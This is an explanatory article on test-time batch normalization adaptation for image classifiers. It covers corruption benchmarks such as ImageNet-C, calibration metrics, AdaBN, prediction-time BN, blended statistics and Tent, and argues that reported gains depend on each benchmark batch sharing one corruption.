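# Test-time batch normalization adaptation and its dependence on how corruption benchmarks are built

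## Batch normalization, corruption benchmarks and measures of calibration

Test-time batch normalization adaptation adjusts an image classifier after training, while it is in use. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Using only the incoming test pictures, without labels, the method recomputes averages stored inside the network. Some versions also change a few learned parameters to make the predictions more definite. Researchers have mostly measured the benefit on collections of artificially damaged photographs, especially ImageNet-C, and the gains there are large. It is harder to determine how much those gains depend on the way the collections group their pictures, which requires looking at details of the network layer, the benchmark and the scores.

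### The batch normalization layer

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map. The numbers are high where the filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of fur, and low elsewhere. One layer may produce hundreds of channels, which the next layer filters again.

Batch normalization (BN), which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced as a way to speed up training, puts every channel on a common scale. Take a batch of $N$ images and a channel $c$ whose grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The layer computes one mean and one variance over all the channel's values in the batch:

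$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nhwc}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x_{nhwc}-\mu_c\right)^2$$

It then normalizes each value and applies a scale and a shift:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma_c\,\hat{x}+\beta_c$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable when the variance is near zero. The network learns a scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$, called the affine parameters, for each channel. These can give the output whatever range suits the next layer, or even cancel the normalization. The statistics include every position in the grid, so 32 images with a 56 by 56 grid supply 100,352 values for a single mean, although values from the same image tend to be similar.

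Ideally, a batch normalization layer would use the mean and variance of the whole training set, but computing them would take a full pass through the data after every weight update. Batch statistics take little compute, and the training procedure can account for their dependence on the weights. When Ioffe and Szegedy ignored this dependence in early experiments, computing the statistics separately and treating them as constants during an update, the model blew up. Suppose a layer adds a bias $b$ to its output and the normalization then subtracts the mean, which contains $b$. An update that ignores the subtraction raises $b$, but the subtraction cancels the rise, so the error does not change and the next update raises $b$ again. Using batch statistics also makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. This is mildly useful in training: Ioffe and Szegedy gained about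 1% in validation accuracy by shuffling the data more thoroughly, so that the same images did not keep appearing in a batch together.

At prediction time they wanted no such dependence. In their words, "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically." The trained network therefore carries stored values, the source statistics, which summarize the means and variances of many training batches. The usual implementation keeps a running average during training that gives recent batches more weight. With those numbers fixed, the layer shrinks to one multiplication and one addition:

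$$y = \frac{\gamma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_{c}^2+\epsilon}}\,x + \left(\beta_c - \frac{\gamma_c\,\mu_{c}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{c}^2+\epsilon}}\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are now the source statistics. A photograph gets the same prediction whether it arrives alone or with a thousand others.

But the stored statistics describe the training images. If the test images are foggy, a channel may have a different mean and spread, and the fixed constants no longer normalize it to the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that the later layers were trained on. Ioffe and Szegedy already suggested at the end of their paper that recomputing the statistics might help a network generalize to new kinds of data.

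### Covariate shift and label shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. Under covariate shift the distribution of images $p(x)$ changes between training and test, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. A network that learned dogs from clear photographs and then meets them in fog faces covariate shift: the pictures look different, and a foggy dog is still a dog. (Ioffe and Szegedy's "internal covariate shift" is something else, the drift in a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn.)

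Label shift is a change in the class proportions, $p(y)$, while the distribution of images within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients had the disease, but one January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray, but more patients have it, so the same shadow on a lung is now more likely to be pneumonia. A detector that still assumes the old rate will tend to miss cases, which is why Lipton and colleagues would suspect that the true rate is above 5%.

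Covariate shift and label shift can occur together, as when a hospital buys a new scanner during an outbreak. The standard corruption benchmarks contain only covariate shift, at least across a whole test set, because they alter the images without changing the labels.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for validation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by running the validation photographs through programs that imitate common kinds of damage. They chose 15 corruption types for testing and set aside four more so that researchers could tune a method without fitting it to the test corruptions.

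| Category | Test corruptions | Held-out corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each type comes in five severities, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as running from "negligible to pulverizing." Some types also vary slightly between images at the same severity; each foggy image, for example, has its own fog cloud. Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on these corruptions.

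Each combination of corruption type and severity is a complete, separate copy of the validation set. The same 50,000 photographs appear once with mild Gaussian noise, again with slightly stronger Gaussian noise, and so on through 75 copies, or 3.75 million images. Researchers score each copy separately and then average the scores. Some papers include the held-out corruption types and so have more copies. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) used all 19 types in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, so they had 95 copies, each of which they call a "split." Averages from papers with different numbers of copies are not strictly comparable.

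CIFAR-10-C follows the same pattern for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Its download record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes files that start with the 10,000 test images at severity 1, end with the same images at severity 5, and share one label file. If an evaluation program reads such a file in order, 500 images at a time, every batch contains a single corruption at a single severity.

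This grouping does not affect the scores of a classifier that uses its source statistics. If all 3.75 million images were shuffled together and the predictions then sorted back by corruption, the scores would be exactly the same. The grouping does matter for a classifier that computes its normalization from the test batch, because all the images in a batch customarily have the same kind of damage. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recommend reporting adapted scores alongside the usual ones, but Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, doubt that such gains carry over to practice.

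### Mean corruption error

The usual summary score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

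and mCE is the mean of $\mathrm{CE}_c$ over the 15 test corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a model can do worse: SqueezeNet, a small network, scored 104.4.

Because mCE divides a model's error by AlexNet's, it differs from the model's own error rate, although both are written as percentages. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with BN and the standard baseline in this literature, has an mCE of 76.7. Schneider and colleagues report that its accuracy on the same images is 39.2%, so its error rate is 60.8%, compared with 23.9% on clean photographs. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 80% of images under one corruption and 40% under another, and a new method cuts a model's error by ten percentage points on each. The corruption error falls by 12.5 points on the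 first and by 25 on the second.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Accuracy does not measure how confident a classifier is in its predictions. The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the network assigns to the class it picks, and a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the fraction of its predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence, for example when a clinic passes low-confidence cases to a doctor.

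The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 200 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
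|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The classifier is overconfident in the top two bins and slightly underconfident in the bottom one, and the absolute value keeps these errors from canceling. If the same 200 predictions all go into a single bin, the errors partly cancel. Average confidence is then 0.81 and accuracy is 0.73, so the ECE drops to 0.08. Nado and colleagues used 10 bins for CIFAR-10-C and 30 for ImageNet-C. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the ECE's dependence on bins and its sensitivity to small test sets as major limitations.

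A useless classifier can also have an ECE of about zero. One that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 for every picture will be right about one time in a thousand, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

The Brier score catches this case. For one image it is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

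$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_{k}\left(p_k - y_k\right)^2$$

With three classes and predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the Brier score is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.14 if the second is. Papers report the average over all images, and some also divide by the number of classes. The useless classifier above scores 0.999, and a perfect one scores 0. The Brier score needs no bins, and a model gets its best expected score by giving the true probabilities. However, the score combines calibration with how well the probabilities separate one class from another. A method that makes a classifier more accurate can therefore improve its Brier score without improving its calibration, which is a reason to look at ECE as well.

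### Calibration on corrupted images

Guo and colleagues had found that networks of their day were overconfident even on ordinary test images, and that adding BN to a small convolutional network made it slightly more accurate but less well calibrated. They did not claim to know why. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues studied calibration on corrupted images at large scale. They trained residual networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, then tested them on 16 corruption types at five intensities. Accuracy fell as the corruption grew stronger, but confidence did not fall in step with it. Calibration therefore worsened too, and users could not rely on lower confidence to warn them of the drop in accuracy.

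Ovadia and colleagues also tried established remedies. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores by a constant, which one chooses on clean validation images so that the resulting probabilities fit. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, ten in this case. The quartiles of ECE over the 80 corrupted copies show how far each remedy got:

| Test set | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
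|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmodified network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Unmodified network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 copies, the unmodified network's confidence was off by an average of about 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling helped less as the corruption became more severe, as one would expect, because a constant fitted to clean images carries no information about noise or fog. Ensembles performed best under corruption but required ten times as much computation. This left room for a method that uses the corrupted images themselves and requires little computation.

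Later work narrows the finding to certain kinds of network. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (*Beyond Overconfidence*, 2025) repeated the measurement on ImageNet-C with six architectures. ECE still rose with severity for ResNet-50 and two older transformer models. Three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as the corruption increased, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and so offset the initial error. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, however, ECE rose along with the error rate, as it had in the older networks. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that results on synthetic corruptions do not always hold for shifts that arise naturally, such as a change of scanner or hospital.

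## Recomputing the normalization statistics on test data

Test-batch normalization, also called prediction-time BN, BN-adapt or AdaBN, keeps every learned weight of a network and replaces only the stored means and variances in its BN layers. Schneider and colleagues count 25.6 million parameters in ResNet-50, of which about 53,000 are BN scales and shifts. Each channel has one scale, one shift, one mean and one variance, so the method also replaces only about 53,000 numbers. It needs no labels and computes no gradients.

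### From the first layer to the last

When ResNet-50 receives a batch of 32 foggy photographs, its first convolution turns each one into 64 channels. The first BN layer normalizes each channel with that channel's mean and variance across the 32 images instead of the source statistics. The next convolution filters the result, and the BN layer after it computes new statistics from its own input. This continues through the network until the last layer assigns class probabilities to all 32 images.

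Each layer must compute its statistics from inputs that the earlier layers have already corrected. Suppose fog raises a channel in layer 1 by 3 units, which raises a channel in layer 2 by 5 units. If someone measures both layers while the network still uses the source statistics, then replaces all the statistics at once, layer 1 removes its 3-unit shift. This also removes the shift in layer 2, but layer 2 still subtracts 5 units.

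A single batch avoids this mistake because it passes through the layers in order. A test set of 50,000 images does not fit into memory at once, so Schneider and colleagues cut the network into short stages when they measured how far corruptions move the statistics. They ran all the images through a stage once for each BN layer in it, updating the statistics each time, and then passed the outputs to the next stage.

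Computing the statistics on a single test batch takes only a few extra lines of code in the usual software, to switch the BN layers to training mode. Schneider and colleagues warn that one should also shuffle the test images so that the statistics reflect a random mix of classes. Evaluation programs normally do not shuffle them.

### AdaBN: statistics from the whole target set

The method predates ImageNet-C. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) wanted to adapt a classifier from one image collection to another without new labels. They began with a pilot experiment on pictures of the same classes from two sources, Caltech-256 and Bing image search. They passed batches of 64 pictures, each batch from a single source, through a network trained on ImageNet and recorded the means and variances of a layer. A linear classifier given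 only these statistics could identify the source of a batch almost perfectly. They hypothesized that a network's weights store what it has learned about labels, while its BN statistics store what is particular to an image collection.

Their algorithm, AdaBN, follows from this. For each channel, it computes one mean and one variance from the responses to all images in the target collection and uses them for every target image. The whole collection must therefore be available in advance. The statistics stay fixed during prediction, so an image's prediction does not depend on which other images share its batch.

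The gains varied widely. Average accuracy over six transfers rose from 75.5% to 76.7% on Office-31, a set of 4,652 pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a digital camera and a webcam. On the transfer from Bing to Caltech-256, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.1%, but in the opposite direction it rose only from 35.1% to 35.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that Bing's pictures are too diverse and noisy to adapt to easily.

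The largest gains came in a task with satellite images. Li and colleagues trained a network to mark clouds in pictures from one satellite and tested it on pictures from two others with different sensors. AdaBN raised the overlap between predicted and true cloud areas from 39.0% to 64.5% on one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other. A different sensor changes all of a satellite's pictures in a similar way, as each corruption in ImageNet-C does to its copy of the test images, while images from web searches have no such common change.

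Li and colleagues also tested how many target images AdaBN needs. They computed the statistics from random subsets and measured accuracy on the full target set. In both transfers they tried, statistics from a single batch of 64 images gave higher accuracy than the source statistics.

### Prediction-time BN: new statistics for every batch

Nado and colleagues dropped the requirement to have the target collection in advance. Large systems already group incoming images into batches of hundreds or thousands because graphics processors handle them more efficiently that way, so a program has a few milliseconds to examine each batch before it must return predictions. In that time, prediction-time BN computes the normalization statistics from the current batch, without using the source statistics. It then makes its predictions and computes new statistics for the next batch.

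On ImageNet-C, this gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 60.28, which Nado and colleagues believed was the best result at the time for a model without extra data augmentation or changes to training. They trained their own network and used all 19 corruption types, so small differences between this figure and those of Schneider and colleagues mean little.

Nado and colleagues found that batches of 100 images gave strong performance on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, and that larger batches helped only marginally. On ImageNet-C, performance leveled off after 100 to 250 images. Sampling theory predicts this pattern. The error of a mean estimated from $n$ independent images shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 1 image to 100 cuts it by a factor of ten, while going from 100 to 400 only halves it.

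It is less obvious that 100 images should be enough for ImageNet, since they can cover at most a tenth of its 1,000 classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. They compared the statistics of a randomly chosen ResNet-50 layer across many batches. Two batches of different photographs had very similar statistics if both were clean or both had Gaussian noise. The statistics of a clean batch and a noisy one differed more, even when both contained the same photographs. They describe BN statistics as capturing the style of a batch more than its content.

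Per-batch replacement remains a standard point of comparison. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), for example, uses it on CIFAR-10-C as the baseline that updates no parameters. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) write that most TTA methods for networks with BN re-estimate the statistics, and that this step brings most of their gain.

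### Blending source and test statistics

With very few images, test statistics are unreliable, and discarding the source statistics does more harm than good. Schneider and colleagues therefore take a weighted average. If a batch of $n$ test images gives the estimates $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t^2$ for a channel, and the source statistics are $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, the layer normalizes with

$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\hat\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\hat\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{N+n}$$

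Here $w$ is the weight of the test batch, and $N$ is the pseudo-sample size, which means the source statistics count as much as $N$ additional test images. With $N=0$ the formula gives prediction-time BN, and as $N$ grows without limit it approaches the source statistics.

Suppose a channel has a source mean of 1 and a source variance of 4, while the foggy test images give a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. (For simplicity, let batches of every size give the same estimates.) With $N=16$ the layer uses these values:

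| Test images | Weight of the test batch | Blended mean | Blended variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/17 | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 32 | 2/3 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 128 | 8/9 | 3.67 | 1.33 |

A single image barely changes the statistics, while 32 images have two thirds of the weight. The idea of extra images is exact only for the mean. Pooling 16 clean and 32 foggy values would give a variance that also includes the distance between the two means, which the formula leaves out. In this example, the pooled variance would be 4 instead of 2.

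Schneider and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with many combinations of batch size and pseudo-sample size. Every batch contained one corruption at one severity. A selection of their mCE scores, which compare with 76.7 for the source statistics, shows the trade-off:

| Test images $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=32$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
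| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.9 |

With one image and $N=1$, the network does worse than AlexNet. Giving that image a weight of 1/17 instead improves on the source statistics alone by more than five points. With eight images, the best score is 65.0, at $N=32$, which gives the test batch a weight of only one fifth. With 512 images, the choice of $N$ hardly matters, though a moderate share of the source statistics still helps slightly. Since 512 images leave little sampling error, the source statistics must do more than protect against it.

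To see what the best $N$ might depend on, Schneider and colleagues analyzed a single channel in which each image supplies one independent draw from a normal distribution. In this model the expected squared error of the blended mean is

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + \frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_t^2$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the true test values. The part with $(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$ is the error from relying on clean images, and it grows with $N$. The part with $\sigma_t^2$ is sampling noise, and it shrinks with $N$. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the best compromise for the mean:

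$$N^{*} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}$$

$N^{*}$ is 16 if the corruption moves the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 1 if it moves it by a full standard deviation. The source statistics should therefore be trusted less when the shift is larger.

The batch size does not appear in this result, but in the experiments the best $N$ rose from 16 for one image to 64 for 32 images. A real network has many layers, and errors in one affect the next, so the one-channel model is only a rough guide. Schneider and colleagues chose $N$ using the four held-out corruptions, and they recommend values from 8 to 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) refines this kind of analysis by also accounting for skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution.

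Adapting to a single image remains difficult. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) say that one reason to adapt without batch statistics is that statistics from a single image are unreliable.

### Results across networks and corruptions

Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting adapted scores, which they computed using batches of 8 images and using all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. With 8 images, ResNet-50's mCE falls from 76.7 to 65.0 and its accuracy rises from 39.2% to 48.6%. With all 50,000, mCE falls to 62.2 and accuracy rises to 50.7%. Batches of 8 therefore give about four fifths of the mCE improvement obtained with the full set.

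They then tested all 25 pretrained architectures in a standard software library, using batches of 2,000 images and no source statistics. The mCE fell for every one, typically by about ten points. Networks trained to resist corruption also improved. The mCE of AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of distorted images, fell from 65.3 to 51.0. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, another augmentation method, gave a network whose mCE fell from 53.6 to 45.4, then the best score for a ResNet-50. Networks pretrained on billions of images, however, gained almost nothing.

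Benz and colleagues obtained a similar result independently. For each corruption and severity, they drew 32 random images and replaced the source statistics with statistics computed from those images. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 64.9. On CIFAR-10-C, eight networks gained about 5 to 11 percentage points.

Averages hide large differences between corruptions. Benz and colleagues also trained a separate copy of ResNet-20, a small network, on each of several CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 3. Its accuracy on that corruption serves as an approximate upper limit for adaptation:

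| Corruption | Source statistics | Statistics from 32 test images | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Motion blur | 65.9% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |

Recomputing the statistics nearly doubled accuracy under Gaussian noise but left it 25 points below that of the network trained on noise. Under brightness changes, it lowered accuracy by eight points. Benz and colleagues note that the losses occurred where the unadapted network was already relatively close to the upper limit. In such cases there is little to correct, and estimating the statistics from 32 small images still adds sampling error. Schneider and colleagues used full adaptation on ImageNet-C and found lower error on every corruption for both networks whose results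 they broke down by corruption, an ordinary ResNet-50 and AugMix.

### Statistics frozen from one batch

The statistics used in prediction-time BN have to match the corruption, but they don't have to come from the batch being classified. Nado and colleagues tested this by computing the statistics on the first batch of 500 images for each corruption and severity, then reusing them for all later batches of that corruption and severity. Performance decreased only marginally on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

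An experiment by Benz and colleagues supports this conclusion, because they also took the statistics from a single batch for each corruption and severity. Their ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 64.9 with 32 stored images. Schneider and colleagues started from the same unadapted score of 76.7 but recomputed the statistics for every batch of 32, giving almost no weight to the source statistics, and reached 64.5. Recomputing for each batch thus lowered the mCE by less than half a point.

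Freezing the statistics has the practical advantage that predictions no longer depend on the rest of the batch, as Ioffe and Szegedy intended. A running average over past test images also avoids depending on one batch. Schneider and colleagues report that it closely matches full adaptation even when images arrive one at a time, though this too requires past and present images to share a corruption. In all of these experiments, the evaluation program has access to the points where one corruption ends and the next begins, which a camera in use does not provide.

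Li Combeau and colleagues tested how stored statistics affect accuracy when they come from a different domain than the images being classified. They trained residual networks on a series of labeled image domains, such as different corruptions or paintings, and then used a TTA method to adapt each network to unlabeled images from a new domain. They then tested the adapted network, with its stored statistics, on both new and old domains. Without special measures against forgetting, average accuracy on the new domain rose from 30.4% to 56.4%, but accuracy on the domain learned just before adaptation fell by 27.5 percentage points. When each domain's images came in separate batches and were normalized with their own batch statistics, the fall was only 0.6 points, so the researchers attribute most of the loss to the stored statistics.

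### Which layers and which statistics matter

Li and colleagues found that domain differences appear deep in the network as well as near the input, which suggests that correcting only the first layer would not be enough. For a transfer from Amazon's product pictures to webcam images, AdaBN reduced the distance between the two domains' distributions of channel outputs from 0.072 to 0.023 near the network's input and from 0.061 to 0.013 near its output. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues likewise saw the greatest shifts in the early and late layers that reduce the size of the grids.

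Correcting the early layers matters most. Benz and colleagues divided each of eight networks into thirds and replaced the statistics in one third at a time. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, replacing the statistics in the front third raised accuracy from 74.0% without adaptation to 83.7%, compared with 75.6% for the middle third and 74.5% for the last third. Replacing all of them gave 83.1%, but most of the other networks did better with full replacement than with the front third alone.

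Nado and colleagues also tried correcting only the last BN layer of a ResNet-20, which worked noticeably worse than no correction. The errors of all the earlier layers have accumulated by that layer, and a new mean and variance cannot undo them. But the layer's position does not fully explain the result. They also trained a version of the network whose only BN layer stood just before the final classification step, and recomputing that layer's statistics kept most of the benefit. That network had learned its other weights without normalization.

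Benz and colleagues also replaced the mean and the variance separately. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, replacing only the means lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 37.2%, and replacing only the variances lowered it to 34.2%, but replacing both raised it to 48.7%. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, replacing only the variances raised accuracy from 68.2% to 79.3%, more than the 73.0% reached by replacing both. A method that works on small images therefore may not work on ImageNet.

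### Group normalization, instance normalization and Fixup

Some networks avoid source statistics altogether by normalizing each image on its own, during training as well as at prediction time. The methods differ in which values share a mean and a variance:

| Method | Values that share a mean and a variance | Other test images affect the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| BN with source statistics | None at prediction time; the layer uses stored values | No |
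| Prediction-time BN | One channel, across all images in the batch | Yes |
| Instance normalization | One channel of one image | No |
| Group normalization | A group of channels of one image | No |

Instance normalization removes any shift or rescaling of a channel. This also removes the channel's average level, which shows how much of a pattern, such as fur or grass, an image contains. Group normalization keeps the differences between channels in the same group. Fixup sets the initial weights of a residual network so that the network can train without normalization layers.

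Schneider and colleagues trained networks of three depths with group normalization and with Fixup and compared their mCE on ImageNet-C with that of BN networks:

| Network | BN, source statistics | Group normalization | Fixup | BN, test statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

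At every depth, the alternatives to BN score between the unadapted and the adapted BN network. The Fixup ResNet-50 misclassified 24.2% of clean photographs and the BN version 23.9%, so lower accuracy on clean images does not explain why Fixup falls behind. Schneider and colleagues think that corruption also shifts the internal values of these networks, but that the shift is entangled with the learned weights. In a BN network, the shift appears in means and variances that one can simply replace.

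The advantage of adapted BN depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, Benz and colleagues measured 83.1% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with adapted BN, 82.4% with group normalization and 83.2% with instance normalization, so normalizing each image separately worked about as well. On ImageNet-C, adapted BN reached 48.7%, compared with 43.6% for group normalization and 34.4% for instance normalization. In all these comparisons, each batch given to the adapted network contained a single type of corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions, group normalization and Fixup outperformed adapted BN.

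### Test-time training

Test-batch normalization is easy to confuse with test-time training, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed around the same time in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Both methods adapt a classifier to unlabeled test images, but test-time training changes the weights and requires preparation during training. Sun and colleagues give the network two output branches on top of shared early layers and train them together. One branch classifies the object, and the other performs an auxiliary task that needs no human labels, which is to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

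For each test image, the program makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task to adjust the shared layers. The object branch then makes its prediction, and the program restores the original weights before the next image. The approach assumes that changes that help the network recognize rotations, for example in a noisy picture, also help it recognize objects in the same picture.

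An off-the-shelf BN network must be retrained to use Sun and colleagues' method, but it can use new statistics immediately. The two methods also need different things from a batch. Sun and colleagues used group normalization because a batch of copies of one image gives poor BN statistics.

Sun and colleagues also tested an online version, which takes one gradient step per image and keeps the updated weights for the next. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, it cut the error by more than 24 percentage points on each of the three noise types and by 38 points on pixelation, compared with an ordinary network. Shuffling the corruptions would not change the standard version's scores, because it treats each image separately. But the online version was given one corruption at a time, so its updates accumulated over images with the same corruption.

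## Minimizing prediction entropy on test batches

New statistics correct the mean and spread of each channel but leave the affine parameters at their trained values. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) also adjusted these parameters, using no labels, to minimize entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. They had found that lower-entropy predictions on corrupted CIFAR-100 images were more often right, and that stronger corruption raised both entropy and error, so lowering entropy might also lower error. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), most later methods for test streams that change over time build on this objective.

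### The Tent algorithm

For an image with class probabilities $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all $C$ classes have the same probability. Take a batch of two images and three classes, where the maximum is 1.10:

| Image | Class probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
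| B | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 |

The mean entropy is 0.74. If an update changes the predicted probabilities for B to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, its entropy falls to 0.94 and the mean to 0.67. This drop is the same whether or not B belongs to the first class.

Before the first batch, Tent discards the source statistics and freezes every weight except the affine parameters. It then repeats three steps for each batch:

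1. The network classifies the batch with the batch's own statistics, as in prediction-time BN.
2. The program averages the entropy of these predictions and computes its gradient with respect to every scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.
3. It takes one step of size $\eta$ against the gradient:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

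Tent makes its predictions for a batch before it updates the parameters, so each update affects only later batches. On the first batch, its predictions are the same as those of prediction-time BN. Wang and colleagues also tested an offline version, which updates the network on the whole test set and then classifies all the images again.

The gradient at the network's raw class scores, called logits, shows which predictions steer the update. For the logit $z_c$ it is

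$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -p_c\,(\ln p_c + H)$$

For the top class, this gives a gradient of −0.26 for image A and −0.07 for image B. The gradient's magnitude is about four times as large for the fairly confident prediction as for the uncertain one, but it shrinks again as a prediction approaches certainty.

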